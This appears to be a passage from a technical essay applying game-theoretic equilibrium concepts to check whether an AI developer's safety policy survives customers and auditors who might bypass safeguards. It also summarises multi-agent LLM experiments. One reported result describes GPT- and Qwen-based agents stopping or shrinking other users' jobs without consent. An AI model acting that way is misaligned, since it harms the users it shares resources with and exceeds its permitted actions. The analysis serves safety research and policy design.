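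A rational check could therefore predict the outcome of this auction correctly but fail when the other bidders change. The study tested only two models from one family, with 30 trials for each condition, which is too few to show how common the problem is. Its bidders also knew exactly what the item was worth to them, whereas a firm may be unsure what it would gain by ignoring or obeying a policy.

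Agents that run on the same model can also have trouble coordinating because they reason alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports tests on groups of nine agents that shared a record of past events. A group could complete up to eight jobs, and its success depended on how the agents divided their requests. In some trials, the researchers gave each agent a number, either the same for the whole group or different for each member.

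| Number shown to the agents | Jobs completed with the model Sol | Jobs completed with the model Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| Same for all nine | 5.12 | 5.50 |
| Different for each | 7.25 | 7.25 |

The last two rows used the same prompts and, over all the groups, the same numbers. With Sol, 160 of 216 requests went to option A when group members shared a number, and 158 did when their numbers differed. The improvement came from how the choices were distributed within each group. Agents with identical information tended to crowd onto the same option, and different numbers helped them spread out. The numbers couldn't help a third model, Haiku, because it chose option A every time.

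In a Nash equilibrium, identical players may have to do different things, but the definition doesn't explain how they decide who does what. People can settle this by following a convention, or because they differ in temperament. But if thousands of customers rely on the same model, they may all respond to a policy in the same way on the same day. A developer may expect only a few customers to use a loophole and find that they all do. However, the experiment has no leader with a policy of its own, and customers' agents would usually have more varied instructions than the agents in the experiment.

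### Separate agents and a single coordinator

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes close to testing whether a group of responders acts as one player, as the Pareto model assumes. The experiment compared two setups. In one, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. In the other, a single coordinator served all the users. The study covered five models and 77 scenarios, in which users shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking.

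The table gives results for two Claude models. The budget and queue figures are the share of the best possible value. The clinic figures are the share of urgent cases in which the patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked whoever lost their slot.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
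| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

A lower total doesn't by itself contradict the Pareto model, because a coordinator can raise the total by completing one user's valuable jobs and dropping another's. The second user may have done better with a separate agent.

Some of the group bookings come closer to contradicting the model. A user might ask to pay more than an even share so that the others could pay less. If the agents ignore this request, that user doesn't get what they asked for and the others pay more. The coordinator honored requests about twice as often as the team did across all the group orders and bookings, which also included other kinds of request.

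The agents often failed because of timing. In 94% to 99% of the team trials that ended in an order or booking, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order or booking. But that agent had received the message only 47% to 67% of the time, because it often ordered or booked before the message arrived. When the researchers repeated failed trials and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honored the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when the trials were repeated without the block.

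Agents sharing a computing budget failed in a different way. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Unless the budget has already run out, an agent that never submits its user's jobs isn't minimizing that user's cost, so these teams don't fit the Nash model well either.

Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per trial, while Opus 5 agents never did. Trials with this interference usually had higher total scores than other trials of the same scenario. Models given the same task and user goals can therefore respond very differently, and the more considerate ones don't always achieve more for the group.

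More communication didn't reliably help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81% of cases when they could read shared patient notes but not send messages, compared with 70% when they could also message one another in the same trials. Better instructions helped much more. The researchers told the agents not to substitute another kind of help for a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success then rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, above the coordinators' original results.

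In the budget task, teams of every size also improved when the researchers added a leader, an agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the single coordinator. The Pareto model may therefore suit AI agents that have a leader. Agents acting for rival companies would first have to agree on one, and Paliskara and colleagues note that shared workspaces often arise without a leader.

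The experiment is less informative about groups of firms or states. Its users had competing requests but no wish to harm one another, and the researchers designed the scenarios so that reasonable compromises existed. Nobody in the scenarios had committed to a policy that the others wanted to get around. Firms and states can also sign contracts, threaten one another and spend months negotiating, while these agents had to finish within a single trial.

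## Checks that allow for error, indifference and malice

The experiments showed that responders don't always choose what is best for them. Policy B passes the Nash and Pareto checks only because those checks exclude the case where the customer takes a risky job straight to the auditor and the auditor waves it through. How irrational the responders must be before this happens depends on the kind of irrationality.

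Finite mistakes can't be compared with infinite losses, so suppose instead that a player who never reaches a target loses 10 weeks. The developer's threshold is still 3.

| Course of events under Policy B | Developer's cost | Customer's cost | Auditor's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer discloses, developer does the job with safeguards | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Customer goes to the auditor, who waves the job through | 10 | 2 | 10 |
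| Customer goes to the auditor, who refuses | 2 | 10 | 2 |

### Responders who accept a loss

In an approximate Nash equilibrium, no responder could reduce its loss by more than a tolerance ε by changing only its own plan. An auditor that lets a direct job through loses 10 weeks, 8 more than if it had refused. The customer could not have saved any time by switching, because it gets the job done in two weeks by either route. The harmful outcome therefore counts as a response once ε reaches 8. So does the refusal of a direct job, where the customer could have saved 8 weeks by disclosing. At that tolerance, the check covers all three outcomes and is equivalent to worst-case verification.

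The Pareto check can have a tolerance too. Suppose a group ignores any improvement that saves no member more than ε. Disclosure would save the auditor 9 weeks compared with letting a direct job through, so under this looser check the harmful outcome counts as Pareto optimal once ε reaches 9 weeks.

These figures depend on treating a missed target as a loss of 10 weeks. If the loss were only 4 weeks, the Nash check would fail at a tolerance of 2, and if it were infinite, the check would pass at any finite tolerance. Achaotic verification also lets responders forgo a gain, but only by the smallest amount that allows an equilibrium to exist, which is zero here. The tolerance in this section is instead a guess about how badly responders might choose.

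In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) study a leader whose follower may choose any option that is less than δ worse than its best one. The leader assumes that the follower will choose whichever of these options hurts the leader most. This assumption applies whether the follower misread the leader's strategy, reasoned badly, or wants something slightly different from what the leader thought.

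The leader's guaranteed payoff can only fall as δ grows, from what it could get from a perfectly rational and obliging follower down to what it could get from a hostile one. The fall is often small when δ is small. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and, for each of the follower's options, some commitment makes that option better for the follower than all the others by at least Δ, the guaranteed payoff falls by at most δ/Δ.

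In the proof, if Δ is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the leader follows its usual best strategy with probability 80% and the commitment that most favors the response it wants with probability 20%. That response is then better for the follower than any other by at least 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so a follower whose choice is always less than 0.1 short of its best payoff has to choose it. The leader's payoff falls by at most 0.2. A developer can't easily randomize between two rulebooks, but it can choose at random which customers to inspect.

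Planning for a perfect follower or a hostile one does not replace planning for one that makes small errors. In one of the paper's examples, both strategies guarantee a payoff at least 0.25 lower than the robust strategy does against such a follower.

Finding the robust strategy is NP-hard, even approximately, though the known algorithm is fast when the follower has few options. Checking a given strategy in these one-round games is easy, because a program can list the follower's near-best options and find the one worst for the leader. The result depends on δ, and the model excludes followers that would give up more than δ of their own payoff to hurt the leader.

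### Errors that become rarer as they become costlier

A tolerance of 7.9 excludes the harmful outcome, and a tolerance of 8 treats it like any other. Quantal response instead assigns the harmful outcome a probability. In this table, the customer allows for the auditor's errors when estimating how much it would lose by going direct.

| Sensitivity λ | Customer goes direct | Auditor waves a direct job through | Both happen |
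|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034% | 0.034% | 1 in 9 million |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1 in 2,900 |
| 0.25 | 15% | 12% | 1.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The policy fails only if both responders err, so the chance of failure falls much faster than the chance of either responder's error. With a million customers, a developer should expect about 17,000 failures if λ is 0.25, but has only about an 11% chance of seeing any if λ is 1.

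Whether such a policy passes depends on whether the developer's requirement limits the average cost or the chance of failure. The developer's average cost is 2 + 8 × the chance of failure, which stays within the threshold of 3 as long as that chance is at most 12.5%. A developer that would find 17,000 unsafe jobs unacceptable has to limit the chance of failure instead.

The table also assumes that the two errors are independent. Suppose the customer can tell when the auditor is about to make an error, perhaps because the auditor is short of staff that week. On those occasions the customer loses two weeks by either route, so it goes direct half the time. With λ at 1, the chance of failure rises from 1 in 9 million to 1 in 6,000.

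### One careless player

Quantal response assumes that players rarely make errors that greatly reduce their own payoffs. A player that has lost interest, or whose software has broken down, may make such errors all the time. To model such a player, we can let one responder do anything and assume that the other knows this and responds rationally.

| Careless player | What the other player does | Developer's highest cost | Policy B |
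|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The auditor refuses direct jobs | 2 | passes |
| Auditor | The customer may go direct, because both routes take two weeks | 10 | fails |

The developer can fix this by finishing disclosed jobs a day early. Disclosing then takes the customer 13 days, compared with at least 14 for going direct, so the customer discloses regardless of what the auditor does. Policy B still works if either player is careless, but not if both are.

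Computer scientists developed general methods for such cases by combining two traditions, which Halpern contrasted in a talk called *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*. Researchers in distributed computing and cryptography divided agents into good ones, which follow the protocol, and bad ones, which "do all they can to subvert it", while game theorists assumed that all agents are rational.

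In a 2006 paper with the same main title, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues studied k-resilient equilibria, in which no member of a group of up to k players can do better even if the whole group changes its plans together. They showed that such equilibria exist for secret sharing, where several people each hold a piece of a secret and must combine the pieces to learn it, as long as everyone wants to learn the secret.

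*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) uses a stronger condition, (k,t)-robust equilibrium, which also allows for t players whose goals are unknown. In such an equilibrium, those t players cannot make the rest worse off, and no group of k others can gain by changing plans, even with the t players' help.

This protection is easier to get with a mediator whom everyone trusts. According to a theorem from 2006, restated in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021), n players can replace the mediator by exchanging messages among themselves if n > 3(k + t). To allow for one selfish player and one faulty one, there must be at least seven players, so the six companies that signed the White House accord would be too few for the theorem to apply.

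The Byzantine-altruistic-rational model includes Byzantine players, who may do anything, and also altruistic players, who follow the rules even when doing so is against their interest. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) has a similar list of types, with a separate one for players that stop working. Under Policy B, only one of the auditor and the customer would need to be altruistic. If the auditor refuses every direct job on principle, or the customer always discloses, the developer stays within its threshold whatever the other does.

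These models usually limit the number of faulty players without specifying which players are faulty. If the developer knows only that one of the two may be careless, it has to allow for a careless auditor, and the original Policy B fails.

### One robust plan or every response

*Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games* (Brenguier, 2013) applies these ideas to games on graphs and adds a number r, the most that faulty players may lower each other player's payoff. One example is a file server with room for two clients at a time. In some versions of its program, a client can get its files sooner by reconnecting at the right moment and taking another client's place, so no plan for the clients is an equilibrium. The program has two unfinished lines with two options each, and three of the four combinations have this kind of weakness.

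Deciding whether a robust equilibrium exists in his games is PSPACE-complete if players don't randomize. If they can randomize and remember the past, the problem is undecidable even with three players, none of them faulty.

A policy can have a robust equilibrium and still be unsafe. Suppose that under Policy B the customer plans to disclose and the auditor plans to refuse direct jobs. If the customer breaks this plan, the auditor loses one extra week and the developer loses nothing. If the auditor breaks it, nothing happens, because no direct job arrives. The plan therefore tolerates one faulty player with r = 1, although Policy B fails when the auditor is careless.

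The results differ because the customer keeps to its plan under Brenguier's definition, while the earlier calculation lets the customer respond to the auditor's carelessness. His definition suits devices that all run the same program, but customers and rivals will adapt, so a developer needs the earlier, stricter calculation.

### Ties

Policy B fails with a careless auditor because the customer is indifferent between two routes. Many models of leaders and followers assume that an indifferent follower does what suits the leader. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) accepts this assumption for a single follower but not for several, because the equilibrium that is best for the leader may not even be Pareto-optimal for the followers. Its leader therefore plans for the worst equilibrium, as in rational verification.

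The same paper warns that the set of equilibria can be very sensitive to the leader's strategy, which is a problem because leaders often carry out their strategies only approximately. With a careless auditor who approves everything, a customer who can get a disclosed job done in 13 days always discloses, but always goes direct if the developer falls two days behind.

Assuming a favorable response is safer when the leader can break a tie in its favor with a small change. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) calls a response inducible if the leader can make it, at least approximately, the follower's only best response by slightly changing its commitment. Disclosure under Policy B is inducible because saving the customer one day is enough. Under Policy A, the developer can't induce the auditor to refuse a disclosed job by working faster, because the auditor has already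 reached its target when it decides.

Ties are much more common if responders only want to keep their costs below a limit, as in one version of the policy-search problem that Bruyère and colleagues studied. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. For instance, an official who has to answer within 30 days may not care whether the answer takes 5 days or 25.

Whether Policy B passes depends on which losses the auditor accepts. If it accepts a loss of 2 weeks but not 10, it refuses direct jobs and the policy passes. If it doesn't care about disclosure and accepts both, it may approve a direct job, and the policy fails. An auditor that insists on disclosure and accepts neither loss can be as dangerous, because once a direct job arrives, none of its options will satisfy it, and the policy fails again.

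Bruyère and colleagues' search adds a running total for each player to every vertex, so with two players and limits of 1,000, the graph may need about a million copies of each vertex. The method also requires the developer to know each responder's limit, which may be harder for an outsider to learn than the responder's general aim.

Another approach assumes only that responders avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse, whatever the other players do, and sometimes does better. Under Policy B, the customer always loses 2 weeks by disclosing and loses either 2 or 10 by going direct, so going direct is dominated. Waving direct jobs through is also dominated, because the auditor loses 8 extra weeks by doing so when the customer goes direct, and it makes no difference to the auditor when the customer discloses. Disclosure is the customer's only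 remaining strategy, so the policy passes.

This check requires the customer and auditor each to avoid any strategy that might hurt them, even if they feel sure that the danger won't arise. They don't have to predict each other's plans. If they avoid only strategies that are worse in every case, Policy B fails, because each bad choice ties with the good one in some case and so none is ruled out.

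### Gambles and unknown odds

So far, the customer has judged uncertain outcomes by their average cost. In Brice's example, someone can either take €1 or play a lottery with a 1 in 40 chance of winning €40. Both options pay €1 on average, but a person who urgently needs €1 will take it, and a person whose life would be changed by €40 but not by €1 may prefer the lottery.

The entropic risk measure puts a number on this preference. If X is an uncertain payoff and E stands for its average, a player with risk parameter ρ values X at

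−(1/ρ) × ln E[e^(−ρX)].

A positive ρ gives more weight to bad results and a negative ρ to good ones. As ρ approaches 0, the value approaches the ordinary average. The lottery is worth about €0.25 to a player with ρ = 0.1 and about €8.50 to one with ρ = −0.1. In a risk-sensitive equilibrium, no player can raise this value by changing only its own plan.

The customer's attitude to risk doesn't affect its choice under the original Policy B, because disclosing guarantees the smallest possible loss. It matters if the safeguards add a week. Suppose also that the auditor has handed its decisions to unreliable software, which approves a direct job with probability q. The customer can then disclose and lose 3 weeks, or choose a direct job and lose 2 weeks if the software approves it and 10 if it doesn't.

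| Customer's attitude | Goes direct if the software approves more than |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse (ρ = 1) | 99.94% of direct jobs |
| Neutral | 87.5% |
| Risk-loving (ρ = −1) | 37% |

A startup that will go bankrupt unless it finishes this month may behave like the customer in the last row. A developer that assumed customers were neutral would consider the policy safe if the software approved half of all direct jobs, and it would be wrong about that startup.

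Randomness makes equilibria much harder to compute. Brice cites earlier proofs that no algorithm can always tell whether a game with randomized strategies has a Nash equilibrium with payoffs in a given range. Risk-sensitive equilibria include ordinary ones as a special case, so the same limit applies to them. The problem becomes NP-complete if each player is either extremely risk-averse or extremely risk-loving, but it can be solved in polynomial time if all are extremely risk-loving.

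Sinha applied a similar measure to patrols, using data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. More risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, so the defender had to move its patrols. The defender could do better by planning for the players' actual attitudes to risk than by ignoring them. These attackers still know the odds and calculate correctly.

In practice, q may be unknown. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) lets the modeler give a range for each probability and assume the worst within it. Its method adds an imaginary player, Nature, who chooses the exact values. The paper adds this method to PRISM-games, an existing verification program. When two players have opposite goals, the method runs about as fast as ordinary verification.

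When the players' goals aren't opposed, Nature tries to lower their total payoff. He and Parker then look for robust Nash equilibria, which remain equilibria for every probability in the range. Such an equilibrium may not exist. If the software approves between 80% and 95% of direct jobs, a neutral customer does best to disclose at 80% and to go direct at 95%, so neither plan is best across the whole range. A check that covered only robust equilibria would then have none to examine, so it would pass any policy.

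The developer should instead look for a bad response at each probability in the range. At 95%, the neutral customer goes direct, the developer loses 9.6 weeks on average, and the policy fails. He and Parker's method, by contrast, aims to find the equilibrium with the highest guaranteed total payoff, so it also assumes the players will settle on that equilibrium.

### Players who want to do harm

Brice's strong secure equilibria allow for responders who would hurt someone else if they lost nothing by it. In such an equilibrium, no group can make an outsider worse off without making at least one of its own members worse off.

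Brice gives the example of three traders who exchange an endless supply of goods. One could help another cheat the third, but the victim would then stop trading with both. The helper would lose its future trade and gain nothing, so it has no reason to help.

Brice mainly studies games in which each player either wins or loses, so suppose the players in the policy example care only about reaching their targets. If the customer plans to disclose and the auditor plans to refuse direct jobs, Policy B has a strong secure equilibrium. The customer can't hurt the developer by acting alone, because the auditor would refuse the job. If the customer and auditor act together, the auditor misses its target.

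If the customer discloses even though the auditor plans to let direct jobs through, neither can gain by changing its plan, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. But the customer could hurt both the developer and the auditor by going direct, without making itself worse off. A Nash check passes this case because the customer discloses, but the stricter definition rejects it because only goodwill makes the customer do so.

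People sometimes pay to hurt others, as the followers in Huck and colleagues' markets did. Brice models such a player as one that always wins, so no attack can make it worse off. Policy B is still secure if the customer is this kind of player, because the auditor refuses direct jobs. But it fails if the auditor is, because the auditor and customer can then hurt the developer without making themselves worse off. Deciding whether a parity game has a strong secure equilibrium with a given result is PSPACE-complete.

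If neither responder can be trusted, the only check left is worst-case verification. Policy B fails this check, as would any other policy, because the developer never moves when the customer goes direct.

For its policy to pass, the developer would have to change the game, for example by building a lock into its AI agent that blocks any risky job approved without disclosure. If the lock takes effect a week after the auditor approves the job, the refusal comes in week 3, just within the developer's threshold. The policy would then pass against every customer and every auditor, as long as neither can break the lock.
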